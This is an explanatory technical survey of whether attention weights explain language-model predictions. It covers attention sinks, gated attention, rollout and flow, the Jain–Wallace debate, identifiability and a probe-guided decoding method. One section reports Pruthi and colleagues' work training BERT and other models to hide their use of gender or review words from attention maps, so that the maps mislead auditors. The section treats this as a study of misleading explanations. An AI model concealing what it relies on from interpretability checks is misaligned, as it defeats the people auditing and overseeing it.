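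$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{0}}\right\| \le C^{L} \sum_{i \to k_1 \to \cdots \to j} \bar\alpha^{L}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar\alpha^{2}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{1}_{k_1,i}$$

The sum runs over every route from *i* to *j* through the *L* layers. Each $\bar\alpha$ is the attention weight between two positions, summed over all heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the positions are the same. *C* is a constant of the model. Attention to the sink takes weight away from all the routes between other tokens, which lowers the limit.

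One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B illustrates this. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. In the example, that token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and close to zero otherwise.

If the account is right, models trained on longer texts should have more sinks, and so should larger models. Barbero and colleagues trained models of 120 million parameters that differed only in context length and found practically no sinks at 128 tokens and many at longer lengths. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention rises from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. The evidence on size is weaker. Gu and colleagues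 compared five families using their looser threshold and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

A third experiment is harder to interpret. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread further through the hidden states when they had deleted the beginning-of-text token. Some of the extra spread could occur because a model that has always seen this token may malfunction without it. In their own small models trained with the token fixed in first place, deleting it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

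A large attention weight on a sink usually means that the head is contributing little at that step. When Wu and colleagues saw retrieval heads fall back on the first token while the model made up an answer, the heads were most likely idle. Counting this weight as use of the context would be wrong, even though the first token is part of the prompt.

Leaving out the first token does not remove all sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes two chat-template tokens in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that look ordinary up to layer 22 and afterwards closely resemble the first token, with a huge hidden state and short keys and values. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that some tokens that attract a lot of attention have long value vectors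 and do affect the head's output. Checking the value vectors' norms is therefore safer than excluding positions by rule.

### Learned sinks and gated attention

Recent architectures give heads other ways to be idle. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, date the systematic work on removing sinks from 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one solution, a learned number $b$ for each head in the denominator of the softmax:

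$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score. The weights no longer have to sum to one. With two tokens that both score 0 and a $b$ of 3, each token gets a weight of 0.045, and the remaining 0.91 goes nowhere. The sum of a head's weights now says something about how active the head is, which it never did in a standard transformer.

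*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still finds a first-token sink in one of these models, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, particularly in the middle layers. The paper hypothesizes that the model uses the first token to add a constant vector to hidden states, which the learned number $b$ can't do because it has no value vector. Another possible reason is that $b$ is the same for every query, whereas the extra key that absorbed the sink in the models of Gu and colleagues could score high for some queries and low for others, as the apostrophe head in Gemma requires.

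The second solution leaves the softmax alone and adds a gate after it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the hidden state at the reading position:

$$o_i' = W_O \Big( \sigma(W_g h_i) \odot \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j \Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A head can now stay idle by closing its gate. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The gated models also performed somewhat better on most benchmarks.

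An attention map from such a model looks cleaner, but I would not call it easier to interpret.

In a gated model with no attention sink, an idle head's weights still sum to one, so they fall on ordinary words. If the head gives a retrieved name a weight of 0.80 but its gate is at 0.02, the name contributes almost nothing. In a standard model, a large weight on the first token would have hinted that the head was idle. A gated model lacks that hint, so a norm analysis has to include the gate.

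### From positions back to words

Even when a position contributes a lot to a head's output, the information may not come from the word at that position. In Luger and colleagues' Zambia example, a head attended to an "a" because an earlier head had stored the name of a charity there. Norms cannot show this, because they measure how much a head takes from a position, not where the information originally came from.

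Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input in 2020, attention rollout and attention flow. Both begin by averaging the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix $W$. To account for the residual connection, they mix in the identity matrix $I$:

$$A^{l} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{l} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Rollout then multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. This adds up the strengths of all the routes between an output position and an input token, where a route's strength is the product of the weights along it.

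Take the prompt "Lima lies in" again, with two layers and new weights. In layer 1, "lies" puts 0.9 of its weight on "Lima" and 0.1 on itself, while "in" puts 0.1 on "Lima", 0.1 on "lies" and 0.8 on itself. In layer 2, "in" puts 0.1 on "Lima", 0.8 on "lies" and 0.1 on itself. After adding the residual connection, the rows are:

| Row | "Lima" | "lies" | "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "Lima" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
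| Layer 1, "lies" | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "in" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Layer 2, "in" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Three routes lead from the final "in" back to "Lima", one through each position in the middle. Their strengths are 0.05 × 1, 0.40 × 0.45 and 0.55 × 0.05, which add up to 0.2575. The same calculation gives 0.2475 for "lies" and 0.495 for "in". Raw attention in layer 2 is eight times as high for "lies" as for "Lima", but rollout gives "Lima" a slightly higher score, because 0.18 of the 0.40 that passes through "lies" comes from "Lima", and the other two routes add 0.0775.

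Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from the final position to a given input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For "Lima", the three routes carry 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05, so the flow is 0.50. The flow is 0.45 for "lies" and 0.55 for "in". These values don't sum to one because each token's flow is calculated separately, with the full capacity of the network available.

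Both methods account for the mixing of positions, but they use only attention weights, so sinks distort their results even more than they distort the raw weights. Suppose every position after the first gives the first token 0.8 of its averaged weight in every layer. Once the residual connection is included, 0.6 of the share still on other tokens stays there at each layer. After ten layers, rollout assigns those tokens a combined 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and assigns the rest to the first token. Barbero and colleagues found almost 80% of the attention on the first token in a typical prompt for the largest Llama 3.1, so rollout would show very little about how a model like that uses its context.

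The equal split between attention and the residual connection is also arbitrary. The heads in a layer might add a vector a tenth as long as the hidden state or one twice as long. GlobEnc, which Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the fixed half with measured lengths. It calculates how much each position contributes when a layer combines its vectors, including the one from the residual connection, and accounts for the rescaling of hidden states (normalisation). It then combines the layers by rollout. A sink with a short value vector therefore gets a small share. But GlobEnc still reduces each pair of positions in a layer to one number, which discards the direction of the vectors.

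DecompX, from 2023, keeps the vectors. It writes every hidden state as a sum with one part for each input token,

$$h_i^{l} = \sum_k h_{i \leftarrow k}^{l}$$

and carries the parts separately through the layers. This is straightforward for attention if one treats the weights as fixed, because a head then only scales and adds vectors. The feed-forward blocks are harder. Their nonlinear function acts on the whole sum, and the effect of a sum is not the sum of the separate effects, so DecompX needs an approximation to divide the result among the tokens.

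*FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) used GlobEnc and DecompX to choose which words to delete from prompts, removing those with the lowest scores. When 20% of the tokens were removed, the accuracy of Llama-3 8B on a classification task fell only from 94.9% to 94.2% with GlobEnc and 93.6% with DecompX. On mathematical problems it fell from 78.6% to 50.0% with GlobEnc and 65.2% with DecompX, so neither method was better on both tasks. The experiment shows that some words are dispensable, but because the scores came from a small BERT model, it does not test whether either method correctly describes Llama's computation.

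### Contributions that cancel or lose

Norms have no sign. If one position contributes (0.3, 0) and another (−0.3, 0), both look important, and together they leave the hidden state unchanged. Kobayashi and colleagues partly address this by adding up a position's contributions from all heads in a layer before taking the length,

$$\Big\| \sum_h \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, W_O^{h} v_j^{h} \Big\|$$

If two heads read from the same word and write opposite vectors, the measure correctly gives zero. But it doesn't detect cancellation between different words, or between a head's output and a later layer's output. DecompX can detect more of this cancellation because it keeps the vectors until the end.

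The effect of a contribution also depends on its size relative to the hidden state it is added to. Transformers rescale the hidden state before each block processes it, so a vector of length 0.30 noticeably changes a hidden state of length 3 but barely changes one of length 300. The contribution's direction matters too. If it raises the scores of all candidates for the next token equally, it has no effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

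One can correct for direction by calculating how much a contribution raises one candidate's score relative to another's. Suppose the context contains the false statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The attention heads that copy "Sydney" from this statement raise its score by 2, while a feed-forward block that supplies the memorised fact raises the score of "Canberra" by 5. If these are the only two candidates and they start with equal scores, the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 4.7% and most likely answers "Canberra". Without the context, the probability of "Sydney" would be 0.7%. The attention to the false statement therefore changed the probability of "Sydney" but probably not the answer.

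Scores of this kind measure only a head's direct effect on the output. A later head may read what the first one wrote and pass on something different. Because of the self-repair described earlier, removing even a large contribution may also change little.

All of these methods also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they miss some of a word's effects. A word can affect an answer through its key alone, by drawing weight away from other words. It can also change the queries at later positions, and so change what those positions attend to. Barbero and colleagues also leave these effects out of their limit on sensitivity, since they do not differentiate through the softmax. Llama-2 fails without its first four tokens, which shows how large such effects can be. Including them requires changing the text and running the model again.

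## Tests of attention weights as explanations

In 2019, several groups began testing whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly on models that were not transformers. In a typical model, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM read the text in both directions and produced one hidden state per word. An attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and a small classifier turned the weighted sum into a prediction. Such a model should be easier to explain by its attention weights than a transformer, because it has only one attention layer and one weight per word.

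### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction should rank words roughly as other measures of importance do. They trained models on seven binary classification tasks (including film reviews, news topics and hospital records), on question answering, and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention weights with two other scores for each word. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a tiny change in the word's input, and the leave-one-out score measures how much deleting the word changes the prediction.

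To compare two rankings of *n* words, they used Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where *C* is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

With the BiLSTM, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task and the predicted class. The correlation with leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The attention layer worked the same way in both cases, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the BiLSTM, which mixes information between words before the attention layer is applied.

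Jain and Wallace acknowledge that Kendall's τ can be low even when two rankings agree on the important words, because it also counts the order of the unimportant ones. Suppose 5 words in a text of 100 matter, both rankings agree on every pair that includes one of those 5, and the order of the other 95 is random. Only 485 of the 4,950 pairs include an important word, so τ would be about 0.1. They argue that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than attention's correlation with either. This argument is reasonable, but, as they concede, it doesn't rule out good agreement on the few most important words.

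### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked whether the weights at least identify the hidden states that matter to the classifier, a narrower question because it ignores which words those states came from. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the classifier again. The rescaling keeps the weighted sum from shrinking to a size that did not occur in training. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. Some attended directly to words, while others attended to words within each sentence and then to sentences.

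Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but the difference was often tiny, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart. In the recurrent models that attended to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of cases, although they typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since any one of several sentences may be enough to show that a question is about sport.

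Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the predicted class changed. If the weights rank importance well, this should take few removals. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but usually more than the gradient order. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In the recurrent models that attended directly to words, they often had to remove a large share of the text before the prediction changed.

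The encoder mattered in this test too. When it could combine each word only with its close neighbours, the prediction changed much sooner. With no encoder, the prediction changed even sooner, and attention weights identified important items about as well as gradients did, or better. A recurrent encoder seems to spread the decisive information over many hidden states, so that no small set of attention weights accounts for the prediction.

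### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace's other test was more controversial. They argued that if very different attention weights would have produced the same prediction, one can't claim that the model made that prediction because of its original weights. They kept a trained model's hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights among the words, which often barely changed the output. Then they searched, separately for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the predicted probabilities within 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

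They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha + \beta)$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is zero for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no word has weight in both sets. For many texts, the search got close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with either. Hospital records that the model classified as diabetic were an exception. A few words usually give the diagnosis away, and moving weight off them changed the prediction.

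Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this search. They argued that the model had learned its attention layer along with the rest of its parameters, while Jain and Wallace had replaced that layer's output with weights that no trained model had produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that such weights are easy to find. An average film review in the data has 179 words, and the classifier reduces their weighted sum to a single number, so many combinations of weights will give the same result.

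Wiegreffe and Pinter repeated Jain and Wallace's analysis on six of the binary tasks with better controls. One control gave every word the same attention weight during training. This lowered F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on sorting hockey posts from baseball posts. If a model does about as well without learned attention, it is unsurprising that its attention weights can be changed without harm. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped the hockey and baseball task, along with a news task. The hockey and baseball posts had also given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations.

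As a second control, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. The attention weights hardly varied on short film reviews but varied a lot on hospital records of patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights look less remarkable for those records.

Finally, they trained whole adversarial models. For each text, such a model *a* minimises

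$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is half the summed absolute difference between its predicted probabilities and those of the original model *b*. The second term rewards attention weights that differ from the original ones, and λ sets how much that counts. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, a single set of parameters has to work for every text. On long film reviews, an adversary reached an average JSD of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes task, a JSD of 0.646 cost much more, with F1 falling to 0.690. Real models with very different weights and the same predictions do exist, then, but Jain and Wallace's search made them look easier to find than they are.

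Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights would help a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. They fixed the network's attention weights in advance and trained its other parameters. The table gives its F1 score with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
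| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than weights the simple network learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. But weights can be faithful to the model that produced them without being useful to another model. An adversarial BiLSTM might move information about "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and then attend to "was". Its weights would correctly show which hidden state the BiLSTM uses, but they would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was" at that position. The test mostly shows that ordinary training puts weight on informative words.

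### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put almost no attention on words they needed for their predictions. In one task, models decided from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues selected the data so that gender was a strong clue, and trained the models to avoid attending to gender indicators such as "she" and "Mr.". In another task, models classified a film review followed by an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and were trained to avoid attending to any of the review.

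The models tested included BERT, with its attention restricted so that the hidden words and the rest of the text could not exchange information before the classification token read them. The attention column gives the share of the classification token's attention that went to the hidden words, in the head where that share was highest.

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, trained to hide | Attention on the words, before and after |
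|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 99.7%, below 0.001% |
| Gender of a person | 72.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7%, below 0.001% |
| Film review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 96.2%, below 0.01% |

BERT could only guess without the review, so the model with 90.7% accuracy must have used the review despite giving it little attention. A low attention weight therefore doesn't show that a model ignored a word. Smaller models were less able to use words they gave little attention. The BiLSTM's accuracy on the review task fell from 76.9% to about 61% when it had to keep its attention on the review low.

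Pruthi and colleagues traced how information from the pronouns reached the output in the smaller models despite the small attention weights. A BiLSTM trained to identify gender had moved this information into neighbouring hidden states, and it still classified over 99% of texts correctly after they set the attention on the pronouns to zero. A model without an encoder could not move the information, but it learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which offset their small weights. Setting those weights to zero reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Multiplying weights by vector norms would reveal the second model's use of the pronouns but not the first's.

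Training doesn't normally reward models for hiding what they attend to, so these results are weak evidence of how often ordinary attention maps mislead. They matter most when a developer may want its model to pass an audit.

### What carries over to transformers

Of these findings, the effect of mixing applies most directly to transformers, because their layers also mix hidden states. The results for BERT also show that a transformer can be trained so that its attention weights don't reflect which tokens it uses.

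Some BiLSTM models do just as well with equal attention weights, but this is weak evidence about language models, because a BiLSTM's recurrent connections carry information between words even if its attention layer does nothing useful. In a decoder-only transformer, attention is the only route between positions. An induction head with equal weights could not pick out the token it has to copy, although a model may well work without some of its other heads.

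The search for alternative weights is harder to apply to language models. A language model predicts probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, so matching its output is far harder than matching one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in Jain and Wallace's experiments, shuffling the weights did much more harm in question answering on news articles, the task with the most open-ended answers, than in the other tasks. Transformers should not be expected to produce the same correlations and removal counts as the models in these experiments.

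The task may matter as well. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports findings that weights were essential to explaining models in tasks with a pair of texts. Answering a question from a retrieved passage is such a task. But in Jain and Wallace's question-answering tasks, the BiLSTM's weights had an average correlation with gradients of only 0.17 to 0.30. A model can depend heavily on attention in a task even when the weights rank the words poorly by importance.

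### When the output does not determine the weights

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed mathematically that different attention weights can give a transformer head exactly the same output. A head's output at one position is a weighted sum of *n* value vectors with $d_v$ numbers each. Keeping the output the same imposes at most $d_v$ conditions on the weights, and keeping their sum at one imposes another. If *n* is larger than $d_v + 1$, there are at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent ways to change the weights without affecting the output. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. With value vectors of 64 numbers and a text of 1,000 tokens, there are at least 935 such ways.

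If three tokens have the single-number values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give an output of 1. It is therefore impossible to tell from the output alone whether the middle token received the least attention or the most. The difference between the two sets of weights, (−0.2, 0.4, −0.2), sums to zero and contributes −0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0 to the output. Changes in the weights that contribute nothing to the output form the null space of the values.

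Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that lies in this null space, and called what remains effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights become (0, 0.2, 0.4), which still gives an output of 1. The first token gets no weight because its value is zero. The new weights no longer sum to one, and in other cases some can be negative. In BERT, effective attention is identical to ordinary attention up to 64 tokens, and the two diverge as texts get longer. The large peak of attention on separator tokens in the middle layers disappears in effective attention, which agrees with the finding that these tokens have short value vectors.

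*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) identifies a gap in the argument. A head can't produce arbitrary weights, because it computes them from queries and keys. If each key has $d_k$ numbers, the matrix of scores for all positions has a rank of at most $d_k$, which limits the patterns the head can generate. Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each, using Brunner and colleagues' method. Every set required scores of a higher rank than the head's 64-number keys allow. This narrows the problem, but Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights prone to being non-unique.

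One proposal is to design models with shorter keys or longer value vectors. One-layer classifiers were more accurate with keys of one to four numbers than with keys of 64 numbers on all ten datasets. This may not hold for language models, whose keys have to distinguish far more patterns.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, tried to restore the explanatory role of the weights. They hold that a faithful explanation must support the counterfactual that if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different. Non-unique weights can't support this. Their solution, efficient attention, removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights. They take the matrix *T*, which has one transformed value vector per row, add a column of ones, and project the weights onto the column space of [*T*, 1]. In the example,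 (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which sums to 1 and gives an output of 1.

They also claim, incorrectly, that efficient weights are never negative and therefore always form a probability distribution. With the same values of 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) project to about (0.76, 0.33, −0.09), which still sum to one and give the right output of 0.15 but include a negative weight. The uniqueness of efficient weights doesn't depend on this claim, so efficient attention can still identify which differences between weights affect a head's output.

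Knowing a head's output is not enough to explain the prediction, because two different outputs can lead to the same prediction if later layers ignore the difference or the classifier maps both to the same class. Naim and Asher report experiments in which replacing one set of efficient weights with another changed predictions. This result is evidence for the models they tested, but it doesn't follow from the projection.

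### Weights without a sign

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a word supported a prediction or opposed it. Suppose a model gives a film review an 80% probability of being negative, with its highest attention weight on "charming", and deleting that word raises the probability to 95%. The model did use the word, as the high weight suggests, but a reader of the attention map would wrongly take it as a reason for the negative prediction.

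Liu and colleagues built a test around this problem in 2022, the faithfulness violation test. It takes the word that an explanation ranks as most important, removes it, and checks whether the model's confidence moves in the direction that the sign of the word's score implies. With $s$ as the score, $p$ as the original confidence and $p'$ as the confidence after removal, there is a violation if

$$\text{sign}(s)\,(p - p') < 0$$

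For "charming", the score is positive but $p - p'$ is −0.15, so the explanation fails. Most of the tested explanation methods had this problem, and raw attention was among the worst affected.

The sign of each item's effect also helps to explain Serrano and Smith's results. Their gradient order started with the items that most supported the predicted class, so each early removal tended to weaken the prediction. The attention order mixed supporting and opposing items, and removing an opposing item strengthens the prediction. Gradients therefore did better partly because they indicate the direction of an effect, and attention may have been better at finding influential items than the removal counts suggest. Jain and Wallace's comparison avoids this problem because they used only the size of the gradients and leave-one-out effects.

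### Input saliency and its limits

Bastings and Filippova drew a practical conclusion from the dispute. People who present attention maps usually want to know which input words mattered to the prediction, and input saliency methods address that question directly. One common method multiplies the gradient with respect to a word's input vector $x_i$ by that vector,

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

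where *f* is the model's score for its prediction. The result approximates how much the score would fall if the vector were zero. It takes every layer into account, including a word's effect on the queries and keys of other positions, and it has a sign. Bastings and Filippova still see a use for attention weights when the attention mechanism itself is the object of study, as it is in research on induction heads.

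Gradients are also imperfect, because they describe the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a word. Suppose a model's probability is the sigmoid of a score that starts at −2, and two sentences in the context each add 5. With both present, the score is 8 and the probability is 0.9997. The sigmoid is almost flat there, so gradient times input assigns each sentence only about 0.002. Removing one sentence lowers the probability to 0.95, and removing both lowers it to 0.12. Taking the gradient of the score instead of the probability avoids the problem in this case, but the same flattening can happen inside the network.

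Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth. They also computed gradients with the attention weights held fixed, which left out any effect a word had by changing those weights. Their leave-one-out scores included that effect and gave similar results, so the omission probably didn't matter much in their experiments.

In 2022, Neely and colleagues applied the correlation test to newer saliency methods and to a transformer. Attention correlated weakly with all of the saliency methods, but for the transformer, those methods also correlated weakly with one another. If the saliency methods disagree, a low correlation between attention and one of them can't show that attention is wrong. Changing the input and observing the output is a more convincing test.

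### What depends on the definition of explanation

The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models with different weights and nearly the same predictions exist for some tasks, and they advised caution to anyone looking for a single true explanation of a prediction in its attention weights. Jain and Wallace conceded that a prediction may have several valid explanations and that a model may be unlikely to produce the alternative weights they found. The experiments establish that a word's weight, high or low, isn't sufficient evidence of whether the word caused the output. They also show that weights from ordinary training contain information about which words matter. As *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes, both sides relied mainly on experiments, and neither has definitive theoretical support.

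The remaining disagreement is partly about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as "an explanation, not *the* explanation", so finding another one does not count against it. This is reasonable when the text is redundant. Naim and Asher give the example of a favourable film review in which a high weight on any one of several passages would be enough to classify it correctly. But if an explanation must identify what was responsible for the output, as Jain and Wallace require, it matters a great deal that other weights would have produced the same result.

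An explanation that only needs to be plausible has to be tested on people, as Pruthi and colleagues did in a small study with three graduate students. Each student saw predictions from three models that distinguished surgeons from physicians. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention maps, but none when the maps came from the model trained to hide its use of gender. They still rated those maps 2.67 out of 4 for how well they captured the model's reasons, slightly below the 3.00 they gave the ordinary maps.

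## Probing attention for the context tokens behind an answer

Attention maps and saliency scores rank words by a fixed formula, whereas a probe can learn from labelled examples which heads to rely on. Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained such a probe in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) and concluded from its accuracy that attention encodes which context tokens a model uses. They posted the paper in January 2025, revised it in February and published the final version at a computational linguistics conference in July. Some experiments and numbers differ between versions, but the labels and main argument are the same.

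### Correct answers that rank second

Huang and colleagues started from a common failure, in which the passage contains the answer and the model still gets the question wrong. They took 6,000 questions from six datasets, half of which LLaMA2-7B answered correctly when it had the passage, and recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. They measured its uncertainty by the normalised entropy,

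$$H_{\text{norm}}(P) = \frac{1}{\log N} \sum_{k} p_k \log \frac{1}{p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of token *k* and *N* is the size of the vocabulary. The measure is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 if all tokens are equally likely. It averaged 0.36 for wrong answers and 0.29 for correct ones.

When the model was wrong, it still ranked the correct token second to fourth in 43% of cases and in the top ten in 66%. Huang and colleagues add in the published version that without the passage, the correct token was in the top ten in only 26% of cases. So the passage often moved the correct token up the ranking even though the model gave a different answer.

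They infer that the model recognises the right token but fails to give it priority. Part of the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They describe the average probability gap between the top token and the correct one as small even when the correct one ranks below 30th, where the gap is 0.24. But the top token of a wrong answer had an average probability of only 0.25, so the correct token probably had almost none. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. If the reference is "1941", the answer "In 1941" would be marked wrong, and the correct token could rank second simply because the answer started with "In".

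### The attention ratio and the probe

If the model recognises the right token, its attention might show which one it is. Raw weights are hard to compare between heads because attention sinks absorb a different share in each. Huang and colleagues therefore divide a head's weight on a context token *j* by its total weight on the context *C*, and call the result the attention ratio:

$$r_h(j) = \frac{A_h(j)}{\sum_{m \in C} A_h(m)}$$

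where $A_h(j)$ is the weight of head *h* on token *j*. A head that gives the passage 0.50 of its attention and one of its tokens 0.40 has a ratio of 0.8 for that token. A head that gives the passage 0.05 and the token 0.04 has the same ratio, although it may be nearly idle, with most of its weight on a sink. The ratio describes where in the passage a head attends and leaves out how much it attends to the passage at all. (The lookback ratio, which compares attention to the context with attention to the generated text, keeps some of that information.)

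Each context token then has a vector with one ratio for every head in every layer,

$$v_j = \big[\, r_1(j),\; r_2(j),\; \ldots \,\big]$$

which for Mistral-7B contains 1,024 numbers. The probe is a logistic regression that predicts from this vector whether the model used the token.

Huang and colleagues selected questions that the model answered wrongly without the passage and correctly with it. They labelled a passage token as used if it belonged to the reference answer and unused otherwise. They collected 2,000 tokens of each kind, trained on half and tested on the rest.

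They tested LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version. The probe's accuracy was between 0.974 and 0.980, and its AUROC was between 0.988 and 0.997. The probe also worked on datasets it had not seen. In the first version of the paper, they trained it on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, and accuracy and AUROC both averaged above 0.95. In the published version, they trained it on one dataset at a time, and the average AUROC on the others was above 0.99. Training on 100 labelled tokens from a single dataset was enough for an AUROC above 0.96.

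A probe trained with one prompt kept an accuracy of about 0.98 when tested with three others. But all four prompts paraphrase the same instruction, and all the datasets ask for short answers that appear in the passage. These tests show that the probe is stable within one kind of task, which is not enough to support the published version's description of the signal as a fundamental mechanism of language models.

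Most of the information comes from a few heads. About 5% of heads had large coefficients in the regression. A probe that used only the ten heads with the largest coefficients reached an accuracy of 0.95 and transferred to new datasets better than the full probe. In the first version of the paper, the ten best heads differed considerably between datasets, though some heads were among the top 100 in all three datasets compared. The published version omits this analysis and describes the signal as data-independent.

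The 5% share is similar to the share of retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues found. The heads that the probe identified may largely be retrieval heads, because in the selected cases the token that a retrieval head copies is usually part of the answer. Huang and colleagues did not compare the two sets.

### A decoding rule based on ten heads

Huang and colleagues then used the probe to correct the model's answers during generation. Their method, Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding, leaves the model unchanged and edits only its probabilities for the next token:

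1. The ten-head probe classifies every context token as used or unused, and unused tokens get a score of zero.
2. A token classified as used gets a weighted average of its attention ratios. With $c_k$ as the probe's coefficient for head *k*, the score is

$$s_j = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\, r_k(j), \qquad w_k = \frac{c_k}{\sum_{m} c_m}$$

3. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives a distribution *U* over the vocabulary. The method keeps only the entries for the model's ten most probable next tokens, which gives $U_{\text{top}}$.
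4. The adjusted scores for the next token are

$$P' = P + \alpha\, H_{\text{norm}}(P)\, U_{\text{top}}$$

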